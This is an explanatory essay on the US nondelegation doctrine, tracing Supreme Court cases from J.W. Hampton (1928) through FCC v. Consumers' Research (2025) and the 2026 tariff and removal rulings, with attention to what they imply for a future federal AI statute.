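# The US nondelegation doctrine from J.W. Hampton to FCC v. Consumers' Research, and what it means for a federal AI statute

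## The rule against delegating legislative power, from 1928 to 2001

The nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that Congress may not give its lawmaking power to anyone else. It comes from Article I of the US Constitution, which places all federal legislative power in Congress. Yet federal agencies write rules on subjects from air quality to broadcasting, and those rules bind people much as statutes do. Since 1928 the courts have allowed such rules under the intelligible-principle test, which lets Congress authorize an official or agency to make binding rules if Congress also lays down a principle for the recipient to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court kept the test and counted only two grants of power that had ever failed it.

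The doctrine matters for AI policy because bills before Congress in 2026 would give federal officials power over the developers of the most capable AI models. Congress had enacted no such statute by late November 2026. Any court reviewing one would begin with the cases below, most of which concern tariffs, oil, poultry and air pollution.

### What a delegation is, and why Congress makes them

A delegation is a statute's grant of authority to an official or agency to make rules or decisions that bind others. Congress has made them almost from the start, and the Supreme Court surveyed the early ones at length in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935). In 1794 Congress let the President embargo shipping when he found that public safety required it, but only while Congress was out of session, and no embargo could last more than fifteen days into the next session. In 1897 it let the Secretary of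 the Treasury set purity standards for imported tea. Other statutes let the Secretary of Agriculture make rules for the federal forest reserves, a power he used to require permits for grazing sheep.

The reasons are practical. Legislators cannot foresee every condition on which a law should depend or settle every detail in advance. Railway rates were the standard example in the early twentieth century. Chief Justice William Howard Taft observed in 1928 that if Congress had to fix every rate itself, it could not exercise its power over rates at all.

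Judges infer the limit on delegation from Article I, which gives "All legislative powers herein granted" to Congress but does not mention delegation. They have often drawn on a maxim from the private law of agency that someone who holds a power on another's behalf may not pass it on. On this view, the people gave legislative power to Congress, and Congress has no right to give it away.

The limit is much harder to locate. Nineteenth-century judges distinguished the power to make a law, which includes deciding what the law shall be, from discretion in carrying it out. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that Congress could leave others to "fill up the details". But an official who decides how pure tea must be is also deciding, in a small way, what the law is, so someone still has to determine how much Congress may leave to officials.

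### A duty on barium dioxide

Courts still use the test from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). In June 1924, Hampton imported barium dioxide, an industrial chemical. Congress had set the duty at four cents a pound in the Tariff Act of 1922, but the customs collector charged six because President Calvin Coolidge had proclaimed a higher rate the month before.

Coolidge acted under section 315 of the Act, which the lower-court ruling, the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals' *Hampton v. United States*, quotes at length. If the President found that a duty did not equalize the costs of producing an article in the United States and in the main competing country, he had to calculate the difference and proclaim the rate that would. He could not change a rate by more than 50 percent, so a four-cent duty could go no lower than two cents and no higher than six. Coolidge named Germany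 as the main competitor and raised the duty by the full 50 percent.

Congress also limited the calculation. The President had to consider wages, the cost of materials, wholesale prices and any advantages a foreign government gave its producers, so far as he found that practicable. Before he could change a duty, the Tariff Commission had to investigate, give public notice and hold a hearing. The President could not move goods onto or off the duty-free list.

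The Supreme Court rejected Hampton's argument that only Congress could set a tax. Taft, writing for the Court, found that the statute itself set the policy that duties should match the difference in costs, so that American producers could compete on equal terms. The difference might be hard to calculate and might change, but the aim was "perfectly clear and perfectly intelligible". Congress could already direct a commission to set railway rates that were "just and reasonable", and Taft saw no reason to treat customs duties differently. He wrote that where Congress lays down "an intelligible principle to which the person or body authorized to fix such rates" must conform, its action "is not a forbidden delegation of legislative power".

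Taft also relied on an older tariff case, *Field v. Clark* (1892), which had described the President as the "mere agent" of Congress, whose job was to determine whether an event had occurred on which Congress had already decided to act. That role is narrower than following a principle, which may involve making a good deal of policy rather than just reporting a fact. Section 315 was specific enough to fit both descriptions, so Taft did not have to choose between them. The argument in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), where Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, was partly about which one he meant.

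### The two failures of 1935

Both delegations that failed came from the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which Congress passed to revive industry during the Depression.

*Panama Refining* concerned "hot oil", oil that producers had pumped in excess of state quotas. Section 9(c) let the President ban its shipment across state lines. Anyone who disobeyed the ban faced a fine of up to $1,000, six months in prison, or both. The Supreme Court found that Congress had set no policy on such shipments, given no standard for the President's choice, and required no finding before he acted. Congress had defined what the President could ban and then left the matter to him "without standard or rule, to be dealt with as he pleased".

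The justices then examined the rest of the Act. Its opening section declared a national emergency and listed goals that included removing obstructions to interstate commerce, making the fullest use of industrial capacity and conserving natural resources. A ban on hot oil might serve the last goal while hindering the other two. Congress had not ranked the goals or required the President to say which he was pursuing, and his order gave no grounds.

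If Coolidge had proclaimed a seven-cent duty or skipped the investigation, an importer could have shown that he broke the tariff statute. Franklin Roosevelt, by contrast, could ban hot oil or leave it alone without violating section 9(c). The section's reference to state quotas limited which oil he could ban but gave no guidance on whether to ban it.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo, the lone dissenter, thought this too strict. Congress had authorized one specific step, and in Cardozo's view it left the President a choice "as to the occasion, but none whatever as to the means". His dissent makes it harder to treat *Panama Refining* as an easy case, though later judges often do.

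The defendants in the Supreme Court case *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935) ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, and a jury had convicted them of violating the Live Poultry Code for the New York area. Ten of the eighteen counts concerned letting butchers and retailers pick out individual chickens when the code required them to take the birds as they came from the coop. Others concerned wages, hours and the sale of an unfit chicken. Trade associations had sponsored the code, and the President had approved it under section 3 of the Recovery Act, which allowed "codes of fair competition" for any industry. The President could also add conditions of his own or write a code himself.

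Congress did not define "fair competition" in the Recovery Act. At common law, "unfair competition" chiefly meant passing off one's goods as a rival's, and the codes went further. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 had used a broader phrase, "unfair methods of competition", but it also set up a commission to work out the meaning case by case, with a formal complaint, a hearing, findings based on evidence and review by the courts. The Recovery Act provided no comparable procedure.

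That left the findings the President had to make. He had to find that the associations behind a code were representative and open to members on fair terms, and that the code would not promote monopoly or oppress small firms. These conditions ruled out some abuses but left the content of the code almost entirely open. He also had to find that the code would "tend to effectuate the policy" of the Act, but the Supreme Court dismissed this finding as a statement of opinion. The Court described his discretion, which covered all American trade and industry, as "virtually unfettered". Cardozo, concurring, called it "delegation running riot".

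In *Schechter*, the government argued that the people in an industry knew its problems best. The Court answered that Congress could not let trade associations legislate for their competitors. That answer is one source of the private nondelegation doctrine, the rule that government may not give unsupervised governmental authority to private parties. The Court also rejected the Depression as a justification, writing that "Extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power." As a second, independent ground, it held that the code regulated local business beyond the reach of Congress's power over interstate commerce.

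### How "public interest" survived

The phrase "public interest" is by itself no more definite than "fair competition". But Congress had used "public interest" in railway and radio law, and the Supreme Court explained in *Schechter* why those statutes were different.

The Interstate Commerce Commission could let one railway take control of another if that was "in the public interest". Congress had placed the phrase in a detailed code for carriers, covering just and reasonable charges, adequate facilities and the avoidance of unjust discrimination. The "public interest" therefore meant the public's interest in that kind of transport service, and the commission had to make findings on evidence about particular conditions. The Federal Radio Commission similarly granted licences "as public convenience, interest or necessity requires", and the justices interpreted those words in light of the shortage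 of frequencies, the character of the service on offer and the advantages of spreading stations around. "Just and reasonable" also took its meaning from context, and Taft had described it as a rule about the service a railway gave and equal treatment of its customers.

Judges read later statutes the same way. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld Federal Communications Commission rules on contracts between radio networks and their stations, issued under the same public-interest language. *Yakus v. United States* (1944) concerned wartime price control. Congress had told an administrator to set maximum prices that were "generally fair and equitable". That wording resembles the language in *Schechter*, but the statute also listed its anti-inflation purposes and directed him to give due weight to the prices of early October 1941, so a court could compare his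 prices with those instructions.

*American Power & Light Co. v. SEC* (1946) went furthest in using context to interpret a delegation. Congress had empowered the Securities and Exchange Commission to reorganize utility holding companies whose structures were unduly complicated or distributed voting power unfairly. The Court read those terms in light of the abuses that had led Congress to act. It also held that Congress must make clear "the general policy" and the "boundaries" of the authority, a test it adopted again in 2025. Under a related test from 1941, the courts and the public must be able to tell whether the agency has followed the law. That test is probably the most useful for understanding what was wrong with section 9(c), which contained no requirement that the President could violate.

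Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, a commentary on the case law, describes how later decisions distinguished the 1935 cases. Sometimes the justices found adequate standards in the newer statute, and sometimes they stressed the Recovery Act's enormous scope or its lack of required findings and procedures.

One objection is that a judge who may look to purpose, history and context can find a principle in nearly any statute, including one passed by a Congress that never agreed on a principle. The Supreme Court had refused to rescue section 9(c) by "ingenious and diligent construction". Part of the answer is that the holding-company statute dealt with one industry and a known set of abuses, while the Recovery Act listed competing aims for the whole economy, so its context could not settle what a vague phrase meant. Still, no federal statute failed the test between 1935 and 2001, and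 it is hard to believe that every Congress in those years drafted with such care.

### Benzene, and narrowing a statute to save it

A court worried that a statute delegates too much power can also interpret it as granting less. The leading example is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the benzene case.

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor set exposure limits for toxic substances at work. The Act defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe or healthful employment. For toxic substances, it also required the standard to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffered material impairment of health. Benzene causes leukemia, and the Secretary's policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise. He therefore read the Act as requiring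 the lowest level industry could feasibly reach, and cut the limit from ten parts per million to one.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, rejected that reading. Many substances carry some risk of cancer at some dose, so if the Secretary needed no evidence that a risk was appreciable, he could impose very large costs across American industry for little or no benefit. Stevens thought that so sweeping a power might be unconstitutional under *Schechter* and *Panama Refining*, and he preferred a reading that avoided the problem. He took "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to require a threshold finding that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing gasoline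 vapor significant. Because the Secretary had not made the required finding, the Court set aside the benzene limit and left the statute in place.

Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote but would have struck down the toxic-substances provision, because "to the extent feasible" concealed that Congress had declined to choose between protecting workers at any bearable cost and weighing lives against money. The four dissenters objected that the plurality had invented the significant-risk threshold. Both criticisms have some force. A narrow reading saves the statute, but if the text gives little support for the limit, judges have made the policy choice that the doctrine reserves for Congress.

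### Whitman and "requisite to protect the public health"

The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common air pollutants at levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the agency tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles. It had no evidence of a threshold below which ozone was harmless to everyone, so any limit above zero left some risk. The federal appeals court in Washington found no principle that explained why the agency had set the ozone limit at 0.08 parts per million. The court left the statute in place and sent the rules back so that the EPA could adopt a limiting principle of its own.

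The Supreme Court rejected that remedy in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the constitutional question is whether Congress has given away legislative power, and that an agency cannot cure an invalid delegation by restraining itself. If a statute gave an agency unlimited power, the agency would exercise the forbidden power by choosing to use only part of it. The benzene case is consistent with this, because a court that narrows a statute is declaring what Congress enacted, and that limit binds the agency.

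In *Disciplining Delegation After "Whitman v. American Trucking Ass'ns"*, the legal scholar Bressman argued that courts could still require agencies to state limiting standards as a matter of ordinary administrative law. That requirement would limit how an agency uses a valid power, but it would not make a statute that lacked an intelligible principle constitutional.

Scalia then found the principle in the statute. It did not specify a number, but it required the EPA to set limits that were "requisite," which he read as neither lower nor higher than necessary. The EPA had to base the limits on scientific criteria about health effects, and the Court held in the same case that the agency could not consider the cost of compliance.

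The more power Congress grants an agency, the more guidance it must give. As the Supreme Court later restated the rule from *Whitman*, an agency needs more direction when its actions will "affect the entire national economy" than when it settles a narrow technical matter. Scalia's example of a narrow matter was the definition of "country elevators", small grain stores that Congress had exempted from certain pollution rules. Congress did not have to give the EPA any direction on that definition, but it did have to provide substantial guidance on national air standards.

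Scalia applied the sliding scale leniently to the Clean Air Act. He did not require Congress to say how much pollution was too much, even for standards that affected most of American industry, and every justice agreed that the delegation was valid. Justice Clarence Thomas joined that result but doubted that the intelligible-principle test prevented every delegation of power that is legislative under the Constitution. He noted that no party had asked the Court to reconsider the test, but he was willing to take up the question in a later case.

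## The case for the lenient test: FCC v. Consumers' Research

The Supreme Court upheld a delegation by six votes to three in *Consumers' Research*, a dispute over telephone charges decided on June 27, 2025. It had not struck one down in ninety years. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson. In her view, Congress may leave an agency a good deal of policy judgment as long as it states the policy and sets boundaries.

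### A 25.2 percent charge on telephone carriers

In 1934 Congress told the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make communications services available to everyone in the country at reasonable charges, a goal known as universal service. Carriers earn more from cities and businesses than from rural households, so an unregulated market might have left many of those households without affordable service. For decades the FCC pursued universal service mainly by regulating rates. It let carriers charge more than necessary for long-distance calls so that local service could cost less. A New York brokerage firm, in effect, paid part of the phone bill of a homeowner in Fishkill, a small town upstate.

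Congress replaced these hidden subsidies with open ones in 1996. Under section 254 of the amended Communications Act, every interstate carrier must contribute to what is now the Universal Service Fund. The fund pays for four FCC programs. One usually takes $9.25 a month off the phone bills of low-income customers. The others support service in rural and other high-cost areas, in schools and libraries, and at rural health care facilities.

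Every quarter the FCC divides the Fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue. The result, called the contribution factor, was 25.2 percent for the first quarter of 2022. A carrier with $100 million of covered revenue that quarter owed $25.2 million and could pass the cost on to its customers.

Because the factor is a ratio of program costs to carriers' expected revenue, it can rise even if the FCC spends no more. If the programs cost $252 million and carriers expect revenue of $1 billion, the factor is 25.2 percent. If expected revenue falls to $800 million, the factor rises to 31.5 percent. Congress did not set the percentage or the total cost of the programs.

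Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, asked the FCC to set the factor at zero, arguing that Congress had given away its power to tax. The FCC left the factor at 25.2 percent, and the group took the case to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The judges doubted that either Congress's delegation to the FCC or the FCC's use of a private company to help run the Fund was constitutional. They held that the combination was unconstitutional, without deciding whether either part was unconstitutional alone. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and also rejected the challenges to each part.

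### Why Congress did not have to name a number

Consumers' Research argued that the contributions were taxes, and that Congress must set a cap, a fixed rate or some equivalent when it lets an agency levy a tax. Kagan first replied that the Court had applied the ordinary test to customs duties in *J.W. Hampton* and had unanimously refused to adopt a stricter one for taxes in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989).

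A numerical rule would also have endangered much of federal financial regulation. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, charges the Federal Reserve Banks "an assessment sufficient to pay its estimated expenses", and Congress set no figure. Consumers' Research suggested at oral argument that most such charges were fees, which pay for a benefit to the payer, and so fell outside its rule. Kagan thought the distinction between fees and other charges too blurry to decide a constitutional question. Deposit insurance helps depositors and the wider public as well as the banks that pay for it. The carriers' main trade associations regarded even universal-service contributions as fees, because carriers gain from a network that reaches everyone and often receive subsidies themselves.

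Kagan's most effective argument used a hypothetical from the oral argument, in which a statute let the FCC demand any amount it liked from carriers, up to $5 trillion. Consumers' Research accepted that this statute would be valid, because Congress had chosen the figure. Yet it would leave the FCC free to do almost anything, while a statute with no figure might confine the agency closely. Kagan thought the nondelegation doctrine was meant to limit how much policy judgment Congress leaves to others, and a numerical cap may do nothing to limit that.

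The hypothetical shows only that a cap is not enough. Someone could still believe that Congress must set one along with other limits, at least so that voters know which figure their representatives approved. Kagan had to find limits in the words of section 254 to show that a cap was unnecessary.

### What "sufficient" limits

Justice Kagan returned to the policy-and-boundaries test from *American Power & Light*. For a fund of this kind, she asked how much money the FCC could raise and how it could spend it.

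Section 254 calls for contributions "sufficient" to support the universal-service programs. Consumers' Research read the word as only a floor, which would let the FCC collect any amount above it. Kagan read it as both a floor and a ceiling. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 pizzas arrive, the friend has not followed your instructions. The Court had read "requisite" the same way in *Whitman*. Kagan also conceded that if the word set no ceiling, Consumers' Research would "not unreasonably" see a constitutional problem. Her version of the test can therefore invalidate a statute, at least in principle.

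But this kind of ceiling constrains the FCC only if the law also limits the programs being funded. If the FCC could define universal service however it liked, it could design an extravagant program and then collect an amount sufficient to pay for it. Kagan therefore relied mainly on the limits on spending. Congress had named the beneficiaries: people in rural and other high-cost areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. It had also described the services they should get. A substantial majority of residential customers must already subscribe to a service, and it must be affordable and essential to education, public health or public safety.

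Kagan's reading of the statute is most open to attack on whether the criteria bind the FCC. The statute requires the FCC to "consider" how widely people use a service and how essential it is, and an agency can consider something and then disregard it. Kagan treated the criteria as mandatory because they form part of the definition of universal service, and the government's lawyer agreed with her. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in dissent that the FCC had announced in 1997 that a service did not have to meet every criterion.

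Like the plurality in the benzene case, Kagan relied on the principle that judges should read statutes, where possible, to comply with the Constitution. Her position was somewhat stronger because Congress had written these criteria down.

Kagan also noted that carriers paid an inflation-adjusted $7.4 billion in 1999, once the new programs were running, and $8.4 billion in 2024. These figures suggest that the FCC has behaved like an agency with limits, but they are weaker evidence that Congress imposed those limits, which is what matters under *Whitman*. The majority did not rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services, because Consumers' Research had made no specific argument against them.

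### A definition that changes with technology

Congress described universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" that the FCC would establish periodically as technology advanced. Consumers' Research argued that this let the agency redefine its task whenever it wished.

Kagan replied that Congress had given the FCC a direction, and a sensible one, by telling it to keep up with technology. If Congress had defined universal service in 1996 as a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago. The list of services could change while the criteria for choosing them stayed the same. For example, a service that few households buy fails the majority-use requirement today but may meet it in ten years.

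She gave a similar answer about the FCC's power to adopt "other principles" in the public interest. Congress had required any new principle to be consistent with the rest of the Act, so the FCC could use a new principle to narrow its own choices but not to avoid the Act's existing conditions.

This part of the opinion supports flexible statutes on fast-moving technology, but only where Congress has given the agency something fixed to apply. If Congress had let both the list of services and the criteria evolve, Kagan would have had little basis for finding a boundary on the agency's discretion.

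### Kavanaugh on other ways to restrain agencies

Kavanaugh joined the majority opinion in full and added a broader defense of the test. He cited early delegations, including a 1790 statute that let three senior officials grant patents for inventions they deemed "sufficiently useful and important". In his view, a President who makes policy within limits set by Congress is executing the law. A grant can be so broad that the President is legislating instead, but that is a question of degree, and Kavanaugh doubted that anyone could write a definitive guide to answering it. He also worried that a stricter test might lead judges to interfere with the President's constitutional authority to carry out statutes.

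He admitted that the intelligible-principle test had "historically not packed much punch", but argued that two other developments had substantially reduced the danger of broad delegations.

One was *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A vague statute therefore gave an agency room to make policy and also let it decide how much room it had. *Loper Bright* ended that deference, and judges must now decide for themselves what power Congress conferred. Kagan, who had dissented in *Loper Bright*, cited it in *Consumers' Research* when she held that the criteria for funding services were mandatory. The FCC cannot go back to its looser reading from 1997 and expect judges to defer to it.

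The other was the major questions doctrine, the rule that courts will not read a statute to give an agency power of great economic or political significance unless Congress says so clearly. Kavanaugh reasoned, drawing on *Whitman*, that Congress does not usually grant such power through vague or minor provisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court refused to read the phrase "best system of emission reduction" as authority for the EPA to force a nationwide shift away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held that a power to "waive or modify" rules on student aid did not let the Secretary of Education cancel $430 billion of student debt.

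Together these rules address part of what worries critics of delegation, because they make it harder for an agency to find large new powers in old or vague statutes. Whether that is enough depends on how reliably judges apply the major questions doctrine, and on what happens when a statute is clear.

### The doctrine and the 2025 tariffs

Eight months later, the Court faced a very large claim of delegated power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate ... importation" of foreign property during a national emergency he has declared. In 2025 President Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs, including 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. The government cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the national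 deficit by $4 trillion.

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorize tariffs. The majority relied mainly on the text. Congress had listed nine verbs in the relevant provision without mentioning tariffs or duties, and the government could not identify any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. "Regulate" also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the Act partly unconstitutional.

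The six justices in the majority did not agree on the major questions doctrine, and the full court split into three groups of three.

| Justices | Does the Act authorize tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and Congress did not clearly authorize tariffs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The Court does not need it, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
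| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | The Act is clear enough, and the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs anyway |

So only three justices used the doctrine to reject the tariffs. Roberts wrote for them that the President had to "point to clear congressional authorization" and could not. He noted that no President had used the Act for tariffs in its half century, and that when Congress had delegated tariff powers elsewhere, it had done so explicitly and with strict limits.

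Even these three disagreed about where the doctrine comes from. Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress's legislative power under Article I, much as the nondelegation doctrine does. Barrett treats it as common sense about how people delegate. In an earlier case, she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. Most people would not take that as permission for two days at an amusement park and a night in a hotel. Gorsuch replied that the example works only because we already expect people acting for others to have clear permission before they do something extraordinary.

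The result only partly supports Kavanaugh's argument. Six justices refused, as he had said courts would, to find an enormous power in two general words. But he dissented, and he would have found the authorization clear. Judges who accept the doctrine can still disagree about whether it protects Congress in a given case, as they did here over tariffs on nearly all US trade.

A more basic limit of the major questions doctrine is that it governs how courts read a statute and does not restrict what Congress may enact. Gorsuch wrote that the word "tariff" or "duty" in the 1977 Act would have been enough, as would any similarly clear phrase. If Congress had used one, the justices would have had to ask separately whether it had given the President enough guidance on setting the rates.

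The hot-oil provision struck down in 1935 illustrates the gap. Congress had clearly authorized the ban, so the major questions doctrine would not have stopped it. Only the nondelegation doctrine addressed Congress's failure to set a policy for using it. Kavanaugh's argument is therefore strong against officials who stretch old statutes, but much weaker against a Congress that openly hands over broad power.

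### How far national security changes the test

Kavanaugh also argued in *Consumers' Research* that the nondelegation doctrine plays "an even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy, because the Constitution gives the President powers of his own there. He thought the major questions doctrine should not apply in those fields, since Congress usually means to give the President flexibility to respond to foreign threats.

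In *Learning Resources*, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett declined to make that exception for tariffs. The government had conceded that the President has no independent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so any authority he claimed had to come from Congress. Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that involve foreign affairs.

Gorsuch would make the exception depend on whether the President and Congress share constitutional authority over the subject, as they may when a statute concerns the use of military force. He reads the dissenters as asking instead whether the President is pursuing a foreign-affairs purpose. That exception would be much wider, because a President can connect many domestic measures to a foreign threat.

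The two sides read the leading precedent, *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), differently. The Court there upheld a statute that let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and wrote broadly about presidential discretion in foreign affairs. Gorsuch pointed out that the statute was narrow, because it covered only arms sales to two countries and the President first had to consult other governments in the Americas and find that a ban might help restore peace.

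### Agencies the President could not control

Kavanaugh accepted broad delegations to the President, or to officials the President could dismiss, because voters could hold the President responsible for the results. His one serious reservation was about broad delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the President may not remove at will. If such an agency makes a bad rule, voters have no elected official to blame. He thought the FCC did not raise this problem because Congress had never restricted the President's power to remove its commissioners.

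He proposed two solutions. The Court could overrule or narrow *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from removal. Or it could apply a stricter nondelegation test to independent agencies, perhaps by requiring them to submit proposed rules to Congress for approval.

A year later the Court took the first course. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC without claiming inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds the statute required. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the Court held that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Roberts reasoned that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues private parties, all of which are executive functions, and that the President must be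 able to remove those who exercise his power. Courts had at first applied *Humphrey's Executor* broadly to uphold such protections for multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

Roberts left open whether the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve, which might be different because of its historical links to the early national banks. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported a 5–4 ruling that let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her post while her case continued in the lower courts.

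For most regulatory agencies, though, *Slaughter* removes the accountability problem that Kavanaugh identified, and with it his reason for giving them a stricter nondelegation test. But it doesn't narrow their powers. Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote in a concurrence that "Open-ended delegations of legislative power have not gone away" and that officials answerable to the President would now exercise them. He suspected that Congress might never have granted some of those powers had it known they would come under presidential control. Taking them back would be hard, because a President could veto the bill and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto. Gorsuch therefore saw presidential control as a reason for the Court to start enforcing the nondelegation doctrine, while Kavanaugh thought it made a broad delegation easier to accept.

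## The case for a stricter test: Justice Gorsuch's dissents

Justice Gorsuch set out his alternative to the intelligible-principle test in a 2019 dissent, in a case about sex offenders. Under his test, Congress must make the policy decisions itself and may leave others only details, fact-finding and tasks that are not legislative. He did not apply it to the FCC's telephone charge in his 2025 dissent, because he thought the charge failed even the more lenient intelligible-principle test, so a judge could accept either dissent without the other.

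### One sentence about earlier offenders

In 2006 Congress passed the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act to replace a patchwork of state registers, which had lost track of more than 100,000 people. Offenders must register in every state where they live, work or study. Anyone who knowingly fails to register and travels across state lines faces up to ten years in prison. For people convicted before the Act, who numbered about half a million by Gorsuch's count, Congress wrote a single sentence giving the Attorney General "the authority to specify the applicability" of these requirements and to make rules for their registration.

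One of them, Herman Gundy, had pleaded guilty in Maryland, the year before the Act passed, to sexually assaulting a minor. After his release in 2012 he moved to New York and did not register, and a federal court convicted him under the Act. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), he argued to the Supreme Court that Congress had let the Attorney General decide whether the law applied to people convicted before it passed.

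Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, agreed that so open a power would raise a nondelegation question, but she read the sentence more narrowly. Congress had announced a "comprehensive" national system and had defined a sex offender as someone who "was convicted", in the past tense. The Act normally required people to register before they left prison, but many earlier offenders had already been released. Kagan inferred that Congress had given the Attorney General time to sort out such problems but required him to register everyone as soon as feasible. On her reading, he could decide how to apply the Act to earlier offenders, but not whether to apply it. She thought this a very small delegation, and warned that if it was invalid, "most of Government is unconstitutional".

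Gorsuch objected that the statute contains no feasibility requirement. The Justice Department had told the Court in an earlier case that the Attorney General did not have to act at all. In Gorsuch's view, the Attorney General could impose all, some or none of the Act's requirements on these people, and could change his mind later. The dissenters in the 1980 benzene case had likewise complained that judges had supplied a limit Congress never wrote.

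Gundy lost by five votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas joined Gorsuch's dissent, and Justice Kavanaugh took no part. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote against Gundy but said he would reconsider the Court's approach in an appropriate case. The legal scholar Mila Sohoni wrote on the day of the decision that its importance for the doctrine lay in what the dissent and Alito's concurrence suggested about the future.

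### What Congress could still leave to others

Gorsuch's main reason for a stricter test is to protect liberty. A federal bill must pass two differently chosen houses and then get the President's signature or survive his veto. Gorsuch thinks the framers made this hard on purpose, partly to protect unpopular minorities. An official who can write a rule alone bypasses that process. The law in *Gundy* applied to sex offenders, one of the least popular groups, and it let the country's chief prosecutor define a crime and then charge people with it.

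Gorsuch also argues that delegation hides who is responsible. If Congress sets a vague goal and an agency writes the rules, legislators can take credit for the goal and blame the agency for any problems those rules cause. He thinks statutes also give people fairer notice, because they change less often than agency rules.

The notice argument is the weakest of these on the facts of *Gundy*, because the Attorney General's rule was clearer than the statute. The Attorney General had said in a 2007 rule that the Act covered all earlier offenders, and repeated this in a final rule in 2010, two years before Gundy left prison.

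The stricter test would still allow a good deal of delegation. Once Congress has made the policy for private conduct, it may let others fill in details such as the design of a tax stamp, Gorsuch's example from 2025. Congress may also make a rule depend on a fact that an official has to find. In *Union Bridge Co. v. United States* (1907), the Court upheld a law under which the Secretary of War determined which bridges unreasonably obstructed navigation. Congress may also assign work that is not legislative, such as writing regulations for paying military pensions.

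The 1922 tariff on barium dioxide passes this test fairly easily, since Congress had set the duty and the President adjusted it within limits after finding a difference in costs. Gorsuch believes that Chief Justice Taft's phrase "intelligible principle" was only a summary of these older categories, and that later judges turned it into a looser test.

The EPA's ozone limits are harder to classify. Deciding how much ozone is too much looks like policy, though it could be called a finding about health. Consumers' Research's *Brief for the Respondents* (2025) suggested that the limits could also be upheld because the standards in *Whitman* bound the states and did not directly expose any business to a penalty. That argument would save the ozone limits but leave in doubt many similar statutes that bind companies.

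Judges applying Gorsuch's stricter test would have to decide how important a choice can be before it stops being a detail, with no scale for measuring importance. A 2025 essay in *Regulation*, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, criticized the existing test for a similar problem, because judges must decide how much guidance is enough and how small a delegation's economic effect must be without a scale for either. Under Gorsuch's test, however, close cases would more often go against the agency.

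### What the first Congresses delegated

Gorsuch presents his test as a return to the original Constitution, but scholars disagree about whether the founders had such a rule. Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argued in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021) that the founders did not. On their account, Congress could not give its power away for good, but an official who made rules under a statute was executing that statute, however broad it was. They found dozens of early laws that let officials bind private people with little guidance. The founders hardly ever objected to delegation as such, though they fought bitterly over other constitutional questions.

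Ilan Wurman replied in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) that there was a limit on delegation. Some of his evidence comes from a 1791 House debate on letting the President choose post road routes. Several members said the Constitution gave this job to Congress, and the House rejected the proposal. A sceptic can answer that members had an ordinary reason to keep the choice, because a post road was valuable to the towns along it.

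Nicholas Parrillo's *A Critical Assessment of the Originalist Case Against Administrative Regulatory Power* (2021) examines a federal property tax of 1798, under which federal commissioners could change the assessments of whole districts as they found "just and equitable". This delegation affected private property at home, although defenders of a stricter rule often say that the broad early delegations concerned foreign affairs or government benefits.

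That power mattered even though Congress had fixed each state's share of the tax. Suppose a state owed $100,000 on land in two districts, each assessed at $10 million. Each district would pay $50,000. If the commissioners raised one assessment to $15 million, that district would pay $60,000 and the other $40,000.

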